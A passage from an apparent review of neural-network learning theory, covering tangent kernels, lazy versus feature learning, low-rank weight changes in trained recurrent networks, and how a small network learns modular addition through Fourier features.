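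f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the untrained network and X is the list of training inputs.

Suppose two training inputs have targets 1 and −1, each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, and the untrained network outputs zero. The formula gives the two inputs the coefficients 2 and −2, so a new input with kernel values of 0.7 and 0.3 gets the output 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. The speed of learning is also known in advance, because the kernel matrix has the eigenvalue 0.5 for the difference between the two outputs and the error therefore shrinks as e^(−0.5t). In the two-layer linear network with small weights, by contrast, a mode's growth rate rose as the mode grew.

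The kernel is set by the architecture and the random starting weights, so its similarities cannot adapt to the task. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) examines an extreme case, a very deep ReLU network that is much wider than it is deep. If the kernel is scaled so that every input of length one has similarity 1 with itself, the similarity between any two different inputs approaches 1/4 as layers are added. The kernel then barely distinguishes one new input from another, although limiting the depth and stopping training early can prevent this.

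Models with fixed features can still generalize. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite experiments in which kernel predictors often did better than ordinary fully connected networks but usually did worse than convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues describe a recent consensus that learning features usually helps in large practical systems.

### Lazy training at any width

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) showed that a model can train lazily without being wide if its output is multiplied by a large number. For example, a model with one weight, f = α(w² − 1), starts at w = 1 and must learn to output 1, which requires w² = 1 + 1/α. If α = 1, the weight grows from 1 to 1.41 and the tangent kernel, 4α²w², doubles. If α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005 and the kernel grows by 1 percent, so the model behaves almost exactly like its straight-line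 approximation at the starting point.

Conversely, dividing the network's output by a factor that grows with width, and adjusting the learning rate to match, turns the tangent scaling into μP. Laziness is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change during a run. Some researchers explain grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, as a late transition out of lazy training.

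Yang and Hu introduced μP in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021), with a long calculation that tracks the distribution of activations as the width goes to infinity. Yang and colleagues later reached the same rules from a condition on the spectral norm. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the weights and each update should both satisfy

‖W‖ ~ √(n_out/n_in)  and  ‖ΔW‖ ~ √(n_out/n_in)

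where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides stays between fixed limits as the width grows. For a square hidden matrix, both norms should be around 1.

The condition works because a single training example changes the weights by a multiple of the outer product δhᵀ, where h is the layer's input and δ is its error signal. This makes ‖ΔW h‖ exactly equal to ‖ΔW‖ ‖h‖. If the activations have a typical size of 1 and ‖ΔW‖ is around 1 in a square layer, the layer's outputs also change by about 1. Larger updates would make the activations explode as the width grows, while smaller updates in every layer would make the features stop changing.

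The gradient for a batch of images is a sum of outer products, which could have a high rank. In networks with 300 units per hidden layer, Yang and colleagues found that the stable rank of a single gradient step stayed below 10 even for large batches, and that the step remained well aligned with the images' activations. They traced the low rank to the activations and the error signals, which both had low stable rank themselves.

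### One hundred million weights

The claim that the weights of wide networks do not move is true or false depending on the norm. Take a random matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, whose entries have a typical size of 0.01. Its Frobenius norm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Its spectral norm is the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur band, 0.01 × (100 + 100) = 2. Now add uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length one with entries of about 0.01. Suppose the layer's input has entries of about 1, and thus a length of 100. The change then looks like this:

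| Quantity | Before | Added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Frobenius norm | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Length of output for an input along v | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Length of output for a random input | 100 | 1 | 1% |

For an input along v, each output unit adds up 10,000 changes of the same sign, for a total of 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1, which is as large as the unit's original value. For a random input, the signs are mixed and most of the changes cancel, leaving about 0.01. The last ratio for the aligned input is higher than the spectral ratio because the random matrix stretches a typical input by a factor of 1, and only a few special inputs by nearly 2.

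The two matrices, compared entry by entry, have a cosine similarity of 0.99995. This small change matters because training builds v from the inputs that the layer received, which aligns the change with those inputs.

At a fixed Frobenius ratio, the relative change in spectral norm also depends on width. A rank-one update with 1 percent of the weights' Frobenius norm has 50 percent of their spectral norm here, but only 5 percent in a 100-by-100 matrix with the same spectral norm. Yang and colleagues therefore object to training methods that set each update's Frobenius norm to a constant share of the weights', including one that Bernstein had helped develop.

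Under the tangent scaling, the same matrix would barely change by any of these measures. The update would have a spectral norm of roughly 0.01, and each entry would change by about 0.000001. The update's Frobenius norm would be 0.01 percent of the original matrix's, and the output for an aligned input would change by 1 percent.

### The direction that one step adds

In a network with one hidden layer, the first training step has a simple content. Let the output be f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, aᵢ is its output weight and σ is the activation function. If the output starts near zero, the error on each example is almost equal to its target y, and a step with learning rate η changes the incoming weights by

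Δwᵢ ≈ η aᵢ × mean of [y σ′(wᵢ·x) x]

The slope σ′ of a ReLU is 1 for about half of the inputs and 0 for the rest. Replacing it with its average gives Δwᵢ ≈ (η/2) aᵢm, where m is the mean of yx over the data. All units therefore move along m in proportion to their output weights, and the whole update is close to rank one. For two classes of equal size with targets +1 and −1, m is half the difference between the two classes' average images.

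*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) made this argument precise for random Gaussian inputs, when the number of examples, the input dimension and the width grow together. A large enough first gradient step gives the weight matrix one singular value outside the random bulk, and the corresponding input direction lines up with the linear part of the target function. The paper also tested a new output layer trained on the features after this single step. When the step used a small learning rate, the new layer did better than one trained on the original random features, but it could not beat the best linear predictor on the raw inputs. It could beat that predictor when the step's learning rate grew with the square root of the width.

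### When the change shows in the spectrum

A change that transforms the features can still be too weak to produce an outlier singular value in the final matrix. The change in the 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has a strength of exactly 1, the threshold given earlier for independent rank-one changes. The largest singular value stays at 2, even though the change in the layer's response to inputs along v is as large as the original response.

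The updates in a real network depend on the starting weights, because the activations and error signals have passed through those weights. This can make an outlier appear at a lower strength. Suppose u is W₀v, the starting matrix's response to v, which also has a length of about 1. A change of strength 1 then doubles that response instead of adding a new one. By standard results on random matrices, the threshold in this case is a strength of about 0.41, and a change of strength 1 produces an outlier at 2.31.

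*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) develops a theory for such dependent changes. The theory computes how the activations and error signals from different training steps correlate in a very wide network, and how strongly they respond to small disturbances. These numbers go into a matrix A(z) that has four rows for each outer product that training has added. A value z outside the bulk is an outlier if the determinant of A(z) is zero. The theory can therefore predict the training step at which the first outlier leaves the bulk.

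The predictions closely matched a network with three hidden layers of tanh units that learned a function of one direction in its ten-dimensional input. The equations usually take too much computation to solve for realistic networks, so Lauditi and colleagues checked only the qualitative predictions in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 under μP. After thousands of steps, a few outliers had separated from the random bulk, which had not moved. The outliers took similar paths in all the networks, including one with 256 channels and one with 2,048.

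They also compared the two scalings in deep linear networks. Under μP, the outliers emerged at similar times and grew in similar ways at different widths, but under the tangent scaling their timing and growth depended strongly on width. This matters because the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel limits how high the learning rate can be. When that eigenvalue follows the same path at every width, engineers can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a wide one.

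The picture of a fixed bulk with a few outliers fails for some larger tasks. In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with many more classes, the bulk shifted towards smaller values and grew a long upper tail. The same effect was stronger in small language models. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that this happens when a network has many outputs relative to its width, since one of the language models chose among about 50,000 possible tokens but had a width of only 768. They calculate that one training step reshapes the bulk in a linear network of this kind. The calculation stops after that step, so this is still only a possible explanation for fully trained language models.

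### What the learned directions depend on

Three further proposals describe the learned part of a layer through the matrix WᵀW, which measures how strongly the layer responds to each input direction but not how the responses are distributed over the units. In the example above, this strength along v doubles from 1 to 2, so someone who knew to check v would find the change that is not visible in the singular values.

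Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, proposed that after training WᵀW is proportional to a power of the average gradient outer product:

G = mean of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes with each of the layer's inputs. If the output depends on only one input, G has a single non-zero entry, and the proposal predicts that the layer will have large weights only for that input. The researchers found a high correlation between the two matrices in many trained networks. They also used G in a kernel predictor, which repeatedly computes G and uses it to reweight its inputs. The predictor learned useful features without a neural network, which shows that G can guide feature learning but not that networks use it this way.

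The linear networks of the previous section allow an exact check of this proposal. For f = W₂W₁x, summing the outer products of the outputs' gradients gives G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers are balanced, G equals (W₁ᵀW₁)², so the proposal holds exactly with a power of 1/2. If the second layer starts much larger, G is nearly proportional to W₁ᵀW₁ and the power is close to 1. If the first layer starts much larger, the relation almost vanishes. With the imbalance of 10 used earlier, the two modes have strengths of 9 and 1 in G but 10.8 and 10.1 in W₁ᵀW₁, so this lazy layer hardly reflects the task structure that the function has learned.

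Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) offered an alternative in *FACT*, which follows from the fact that training with weight decay eventually stops. At that point, the gradient of the loss exactly cancels the shrinkage, so that mean(δxᵀ) + βW = 0, where β is the strength of the weight decay. Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left gives

WᵀW = −(1/β) × mean of (g xᵀ)

where g = Wᵀδ is the rate at which the loss rises with each of the layer's inputs. Unlike the earlier proposal, this is a theorem about any layer that has stopped changing under weight decay. It needs no unknown power, but it does not apply to a run without weight decay or one that stops early. And since g depends on W, the equation states what finished weights must satisfy, and leaves open how they got there.

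Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, tested directly whether such a matrix contains what a layer has learned. Dividing WᵀW by the number of units gives the covariance of the units' incoming weights, if their mean is zero. In their rainbow model, each unit's weights are a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with a learned covariance, after a rotation that matches the layer to the one below. The researchers estimated these covariances in trained image classifiers and drew entirely new weights from them. The resulting networks performed similarly to the trained ones, so in those networks the covariances were enough for most of the performance. Training had also concentrated the covariances in relatively few directions.

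### Do kernel networks learn features?

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to deny features to networks in the kernel regime. A single unit may hardly change, but a layer has many units, and the change in the whole layer need not vanish. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, and measured how far the last hidden layer moved:

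| Measure | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the layer's total change | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They also prove that the dot product between the hidden activity of two inputs varies during training, even as the width goes to infinity.

The first part of the argument agrees with the standard theory. If each of n units changes by about 1/√n, the whole layer's change has a length of about 1 at every width. But the layer's activity has a length of about √n, so the relative change shrinks as 1/√n, as Yang and colleagues observed. The proof has the same limitation. A dot product over n units is of order n, but under the tangent scaling it changes only by order 1, so its relative change shrinks as 1/n.

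The measurements do not fit the kernel limit. In that limit, tripling the width should leave the total change about the same and reduce the change in a typical unit by a factor of 1.7. In the experiment, the total change more than doubled and the largest single change grew by 44 percent. If the layer's length grew by the usual factor of 1.7, the change also grew relative to that length. These networks were probably not approaching the kernel regime under the training settings used, but two widths are too few to establish a trend.

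The argument is stronger as a criticism of an earlier test by Yang and Hu, who trained word representations and used them to solve analogies. Representations from the infinite-width kernel limit scored close to zero, and those from μP did clearly better. St-Arnaud and colleagues object that the network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and that each word had its own input unit, so the starting representations of different words were unrelated. With a second hidden layer and ReLU units, the starting representations are correlated.

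But that correlation contains no information about meaning. The inputs for any two different words are orthogonal, and the formula for wide ReLU layers gives every such pair a similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, after the first hidden layer. This makes "cat" as close to "dog" as it is to "Tuesday". Any differences must come from training, but in the kernel limit the changes it makes become too small, relative to the layer's activity, to affect the similarity between two words. The output layer can still use these changes, because its weights add them up along the direction in which they agree. A linear probe that found this direction could detect them too, although CKA would score the layer as almost unchanged.

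## Recurrent networks trained on simple laboratory tasks

Training changes recurrent networks that learn simple tasks much as it changed the wide networks of the previous section, by adding a few strong directions to a large random matrix. The units of a recurrent network send their activity back to one another, so the network can store information about an input after the input ends. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits, training them on tasks that animals perform in the laboratory and comparing the resulting activity with recordings of neurons.

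Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 units on three such tasks. The units' internal states x change according to

dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + input

where W is the matrix of recurrent weights and φ is the tanh function, which converts each state into an activation. A unit that receives nothing decays to zero. Each input channel reaches the units through its own list of weights, the input vector, and each output is a sum of the activations weighted by an output vector.

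| Task | What the network has to report | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | the sign of the latest pulse in a channel | 2 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision | whether the relevant one of two noisy signals is positive or negative on average | 4 | 1 |
| Delayed comparison | which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger | 1 | 2 |

### How many directions each task needed

The researchers wrote the trained matrix as W = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the random initial matrix and ΔW is the change from training. The entries of W₀ were independent random numbers of typical size g/√N, where N is the number of units and g sets the strength of the initial connections. The training procedure did not limit the rank of ΔW, which could have reached 256.

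They computed the singular value decomposition of ΔW, added only its R largest components to the initial weights W₀, and measured the loss. In networks that started without recurrent weights (g = 0), the loss fell to about zero with two components for the flip-flop task, four for the context-dependent decision and six for the delayed comparison. With random starting weights, two to ten components were enough to bring the loss below 5 percent of its initial value. The number needed rose with g in the flip-flop task and changed less in the other two. The networks were trained with Adam, which can raise the rank of an update, but plain gradient descent gave similar results, though training was slower.

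The final matrix W still has full rank, because W₀ does. Schuessler and colleagues also tested this on an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores) trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Keeping ten components of the change in each truncated matrix was enough to recover the final accuracy. When they truncated the whole matrices instead, they had to keep more than half of the 256 components to come close to that accuracy.

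### Why a simple task produces a low-rank change

To explain the low rank, Schuessler and colleagues analysed a linear network with one input vector m and one output vector w, both random and of length about 1. Only W changes during training, and a constant input of 1 has to bring the output to a target ẑ. The activity settles at a fixed point, where the output is

z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m

For small enough weights, the inverse equals I + W + W² + …, whose terms stand for activity that has passed through the recurrent connections zero times, once, twice and so on. If t now stands for training time, gradient descent gives

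dW/dt = (ẑ − z) (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹ w mᵀ (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the outer product of two vectors, so each step has rank one. If W₀ is zero, the first step adds a multiple of wmᵀ, which converts the input pattern directly into the output pattern. The vectors in later steps are combinations of w and m, so the total change has rank at most two. The first component grows in proportion to training time and the second in proportion to the cube of training time, so learning is over before the second becomes large.

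Random starting weights, with g below 1 to keep the network stable, amplify both patterns. Let B = (I − W₀)⁻¹. The input now produces the activity Bm, and the output is most sensitive to activity that enters the network along Bᵀw. In a large network, the squared length of each vector is β = 1/(1 − g²). The first step links the two by adding a multiple of (Bᵀw)(Bm)ᵀ. This makes the gradient β times larger and the initial rise of the output β² times faster. If one extends this first step until the output reaches its target, the theory predicts:

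| Starting strength g | Learning time | Size of ΔW, divided by ẑ | Loss after shuffling W₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 93% |

The last column gives the loss after shuffling the entries of W₀ in the trained network, as a share of the initial loss. Shuffling keeps the entries' statistics but destroys their relation to ΔW, so the learned change is no longer amplified. Simulations agreed well with the predicted scaling of learning time and size, but only roughly with the predicted effect of shuffling.

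The nonlinear networks behaved similarly. Stronger starting weights made learning faster, up to the strength at which the activity became chaotic. Shuffling these weights after training severely damaged performance unless they were very weak, which shows that the trained networks relied on their particular random matrices. This test isolates the relation between W₀ and ΔW less cleanly than the linear model does, because training had also adapted the input and output vectors.

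Random starting weights can also supply directions that a task would otherwise lack. In one example, a linear network with identical input and output vectors had to produce an oscillation, which requires a weight change of at least rank two. When the recurrent weights started at zero, every update used the same vector and learning failed. With random starting weights, the network learned the oscillation.

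In the linear model without starting weights, the number of input and output vectors limits the rank. The nonlinear tasks don't follow this rule. The delayed comparison task has the fewest input and output channels (three) but needed the most components (six). Schuessler and colleagues suggest that nonlinear units can create further directions, and they note that there is no agreed measure of a task's dimension.

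The size of ΔW hardly depended on the number of units, whereas the Frobenius norm of W₀ is g√N. The relative change therefore shrinks as the network grows, which resembles lazy training. But a small change in the weights can strongly affect how a recurrent network responds. If the recurrent weights multiply an activity pattern by λ, its eigenvalue, a linear network amplifies an input along that pattern by 1/(1 − λ). Raising λ from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the response, and a linear approximation around the starting weights becomes inaccurate as λ approaches 1.

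### What a rank-one term does to activity

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, approached the same structure from the other side. They chose a low-rank matrix, added it to a random one, and calculated the activity that resulted. A rank-one term has the form uvᵀ/N. It multiplies the activations φ(x) to give κu, where

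κ = v·φ(x)/N

The term measures how closely the activity matches the pattern v and feeds back the pattern u in proportion. With an external input I, the average state of the units at equilibrium is κu + I. Individual units can respond in very different ways, but apart from the effects of the random weights, the network's activity stays in the plane spanned by u and I.

The result depends on the overlap between the two vectors, u·v/N. In a network without random weights, where every entry of u is +1 or −1 and v = su, the overlap is s, and κ = s tanh κ at equilibrium. If s = 0.5, the only solution is κ = 0 and any activity dies away. If s = 2, the network can also rest at κ = 1.92 or κ = −1.92. A brief input along v can push it into one of these states, and it stays there after the input ends, so the rank-one term stores a sign. Two such terms could store two signs, which fits the two components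 the flip-flop networks needed.

If u and v are orthogonal, the term produces no lasting activity by itself. An input that overlaps with v still produces a response along u, so the network responds to one pattern by producing another. Random weights add activity in all the other directions and reduce κ. If they are strong enough, they make the activity fluctuate chaotically.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed a network that makes context-dependent decisions with a structured part of rank two, whereas the trained networks used four components for a task of this kind. Gradient descent may therefore produce a higher rank than a task requires. The theory assumes that the structured part is independent of the random weights. Shuffling suggests that this assumption fails after training, so the theory explains how low-rank terms can work but does not directly predict the activity of a trained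 network.

### Low rank throughout training

A change can have low rank at every moment and still pass through many directions in the course of training. To test for this, Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, stacked the weight matrices from successive trials into a three-dimensional table. Its tensor rank is the smallest R for which the matrix on every trial k is

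W⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σᵣ cᵣ⁽ᵏ⁾ aᵣbᵣᵀ

with r running from 1 to R. The vectors aᵣ and bᵣ stay fixed for the whole run, and only their strengths cᵣ change. If training introduces new directions along the way, the tensor rank rises even when each single matrix has low rank.

A network learned to push a simulated hand towards a target. It then adapted to a sideways force that grew with the hand's speed, and readapted when the force was removed after 100 trials. The initial training produced a weight change of rank three. The adaptation and readaptation produced much smaller updates, of tensor rank two and in different directions from the initial change.

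Their mathematical results explain part of this. The gradient of a recurrent network is the sum, over all moments of a trial, of the outer product of the error signal and the activations. If either of the two stays close to a few directions, the gradient has only a few large singular values, even in nonlinear networks. For linear networks, under a condition on the initial activity, they proved that the weight matrix never exceeds rank 2R₀ + p + q, where R₀ is the rank of the starting weights, p the number of inputs and q the number of outputs. The tensor rank is at most the square of this number. With starting weights of zero, one input and one output, the limits are two and four. If the starting weights are random and full-rank, the formula gives no useful limit, and only the argument about the gradient's singular values applies.

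### The rank of the starting connectivity

So far the starting matrix was either zero or fully random. Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024), in *How Connectivity Structure Shapes Rich and Lazy Learning in Neural Circuits*, varied its rank while holding its Frobenius norm constant. They cut random matrices down to fewer components, rescaled them, and used them as the starting weights of recurrent networks, which they trained on three laboratory tasks and on handwritten digits that arrived piece by piece. Training changed the weights, the similarities between hidden responses to different inputs, and the tangent kernel more in networks with low-rank starts, so learning was lazier in those with high-rank starts.

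Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer linear feedforward network, averaged over random tasks. To see why it holds, suppose the inputs have 100 independent, equally strong directions, and training makes the hidden layer respond almost entirely to the one that matters for the task. If the small starting weights covered all directions equally, the pairwise similarities between hidden responses before training have a cosine of 0.1 with those after training. If the starting weights responded to a single random direction, the cosine averages 0.01, because that direction is almost orthogonal to the task's. But if they already responded to the task's direction, the cosine is 1. A low-rank start that matches the task can therefore make learning lazy, and simulations confirmed this exception in recurrent networks.

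These measures compare a network with its own starting point. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, a 2025 follow-up, argues that they can miss differences in how much task information low-rank and high-rank networks can encode in absolute terms.

Starting weights can also differ in ways that affect learning but not the untrained network's output. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied linear networks whose recurrent matrix was restricted to rank one. Such a network has four vectors, one for the input, one for the output and two for the recurrent term. Four of the six dot products between these vectors completely determine the network's output. The other two and the lengths of the vectors do not affect the output, but they do affect the gradient. Ger and Barak built two networks that differed only in these quantities. Before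 training, the networks produced identical outputs, even when the inputs contained noise. During training, only one network's loss went through a long plateau.

### More complex tasks

In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 1,024 units to reproduce the activity of eight muscles during 27 different arm reaches by a macaque. A single parameter, γ, set how much training restructured the initially random recurrent weights. Near γ = 0, the network effectively learned only its output weights. All the networks reproduced the muscle activity accurately, but with larger γ, more eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix moved out of the random bulk. Removing these outliers one at a time often damaged performance substantially, while removing eigenvalues from the bulk had almost no effect. These removals show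 that performance depended on relatively few directions, although the eigenvalues of the final matrix do not give the rank of the change.

The amount of restructuring also affected what the networks could do beyond their training. In a simpler task, Clark and colleagues trained networks on one period of an oscillation and then let them keep running. All of them fitted the training period well. Afterwards, the oscillation continued in networks with large γ, while the activity became chaotic in those with small γ.

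*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) examines networks that have to remember continuous quantities and in which the units' combined activity scales down each unit's response. When the researchers wrote the recurrent matrices of a 128-unit network as products of two thinner ones, with ranks limited to between 8 and 32, training reduced the effective rank even further, to well below that of the unrestricted network. They attribute the extra reduction to the factorized form, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

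### Comparisons with brains

Researchers can subtract an artificial network's starting weights, remove components and measure how much worse the network performs. They can't do this with the connections in a learning animal's brain, so the evidence from brains is indirect. Pellegrino and colleagues fitted their low-tensor-rank model to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a macaque that was adapting to a force on its arm. With five components, the model predicted held-out activity about as well as a model whose weights could vary freely from trial to trial. But a model whose weights never changed explained only about 5 percent less of the variance, so the result depends on a small part of the recorded activity. To check their method, they also fitted the model to activity from their own trained network, and it recovered the main features of the known weight changes.

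Such fits also depend on assumptions about what lies outside the recordings. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that unconnected neurons with suitable external inputs could produce any observed activity. They ruled this out by assuming that inputs stayed the same across trials of the same type. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring recurrent weights from recordings, imposes low rank because many different matrices can reproduce the same activity. Since the method assumes low rank, the low rank of its fitted models is not evidence that the brain's connections are low-rank.

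Clark and colleagues used CKA to compare activity in their networks with recordings from macaque motor cortex. Networks with random recurrent weights matched poorly, and for most settings with g above 1, the match was best when γ was around 0.1. They conclude that a largely random circuit with a small amount of learned structure could explain the recordings. Because the comparison only covers activity, other circuits might match the recordings too.

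Measurements of brain wiring give more direct information, though not about learning. Liu and colleagues found that a connectivity matrix based on electron microscopy of brain tissue had a lower effective rank than a random one, and that artificial networks starting from it changed more during training. They still consider it an open question how much brains use low-rank connectivity. The theory of low-rank change also assumes gradient descent, and Pellegrino and colleagues leave open whether it extends to local learning rules, in which each connection changes according to the activity of the neurons it joins.

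## A small network that learns modular addition

Schuessler and colleagues could count the directions that training added to their recurrent networks but could not give a formula for what each one computed. For small networks that learn modular addition, researchers can write down the computation almost completely. Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. If p = 5, then 2 + 4 leaves 1, just as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network has one input unit for each number and one output score for each possible answer, and it chooses the answer with the highest score. This encoding doesn't indicate that 3 comes between 2 and 4, so the network has to learn any such order from the examples.

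### Grokking

Networks often memorize the sums in their training data long before they can answer any others. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with two layers. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), some researchers suspected that grokking happened only in transformers, until others found it in plain fully connected networks.

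Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. An embedding matrix turns each number into 128 activations. Four attention heads then combine the activations of the two numbers, in proportions that depend on the numbers, and the result passes through 512 ReLU units to the output. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using Adam with strong weight decay. It memorized these pairs after about 1,400 passes through them. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes, then rose to nearly 100 percent.

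### Numbers as waves

The trained network represents each number j by the values of waves, cos(wj) and sin(wj), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. This places the numbers around a circle. For p = 5 and k = 1, neighbours are 72 degrees apart:

| Number j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(wj) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| sin(wj) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

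Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and products of the waves achieve this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For a = 2 and b = 4, the first line gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31 and the second gives 0.95. These are the coordinates of the number 1. The output layer then computes a score for each possible answer c:

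cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The scores for c = 0 to 4 are 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, so the network answers 1.

With p = 113, a single frequency leaves almost no gap between the right answer and some wrong answers. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, so the network needs a third frequency to rule it out.

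### What the trained weights contain

Nanda and colleagues analysed the embedding matrix with a Fourier transform, which expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later layers used 5 of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Two attention heads multiplied waves of a single frequency, while the other two mainly strengthened the waves. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the unit's activity.

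The matrix that converts the hidden units' activity into scores had almost exactly rank ten, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five frequencies. The remainder made up less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's Frobenius norm. Networks trained from four other random starts used the same method, but with three or four frequencies, which varied between starts.

The researchers then tested whether the network needed these directions. Keeping only the ten directions of hidden activity halved the loss on unseen pairs, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000012. Removing them and keeping the other 502 raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by scoring all 113 answers equally. Deleting a direction from the activity has the same effect on the scores as deleting it from the matrix that multiplies the activity, so this experiment is equivalent to editing the learned weights.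 Separately, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

### Multiplying without attention heads

A plain two-layer network has no attention heads to multiply waves, but its hidden units can produce the same products. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network, with p = 23 and 512 ReLU units, on all pairs. Each unit's input weights came to follow a wave of a single frequency, cos(wj + φ), and its output weights came to follow another wave of the same frequency, cos(wj + ψ). The shifts φ and ψ are called phases, and ψ was always twice φ.

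The reason is easiest to see if the units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. For the numbers a and b, a unit's summed input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

Squaring the last factor doubles its angle and produces a term with cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). The output weight for answer c multiplies this by cos(wc + ψ), and one part of the product is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ). This part peaks at the right answer for every pair (a, b) only if ψ = 2φ.

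The other parts of the product depend on the unit's phase, so they cancel when many units have evenly spread phases. The factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) doesn't cancel, and it makes each frequency contribute little to the scores for some pairs of a and b. He and colleagues proved that with equally many units at every frequency, the scores are proportional to −1 + p/2 for the right answer, −1 + p/4 for the wrong answers 2a and 2b, and −1 for all others. For 2 + 4 with p = 5, these values are 1.5 for the answer 1, 0.25 for 3 and 4, and −1 for 0 and 2.

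A ReLU works too, because it equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the half-input terms cancel across units. He and colleagues checked this by replacing the ReLU after training. The network still answered every pair correctly with the absolute value or the square. With x or x³, which have no symmetric part like the absolute value, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, roughly the level of guessing.

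### Competition between frequencies

A unit's random starting weights contain every frequency in some amount. To explain why one frequency takes over, He and colleagues analysed squaring units that start with small weights and train on all pairs. At first, each frequency in each unit then develops independently of the others. If α and β are the strengths of its input and output waves, and D = 2φ − ψ is their misalignment, the equations are

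dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D  and  dβ/dt = pα² cos D

If the two strengths start equal, D also moves towards zero, faster when the waves are stronger. A badly misaligned frequency therefore shrinks before it grows, while one that starts well aligned grows immediately.

As in the two-layer linear network, the equations conserve a balance between the layers, here α² − 2β². If this balance is zero and the phases are aligned, then dβ/dt = 2pβ², and

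β(t) = β₀ / (1 − 2pβ₀t)

If two frequencies in a unit start with β at 0.010 and 0.008, and time is scaled so that 2p = 1, they reach 0.10 and 0.029 at t = 90, and 1.0 and 0.038 at t = 99. The larger β, which started 25 percent ahead, is then 26 times the smaller. In the linear network, two modes with the same s would have kept their original ratio during early growth. The formula stops applying once the outputs are no longer small, but by then one frequency already dominates the unit.

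He and colleagues also proved that if all frequencies start equally strong, the best-aligned one very probably comes to dominate. They call this a lottery-ticket mechanism, after the "winning tickets" of pruning research, small subnetworks that train well by themselves. The proofs do not cover ReLU units, but in experiments these units largely kept the frequency they started with and developed only weak waves at multiples of it.

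### Following the waves through training

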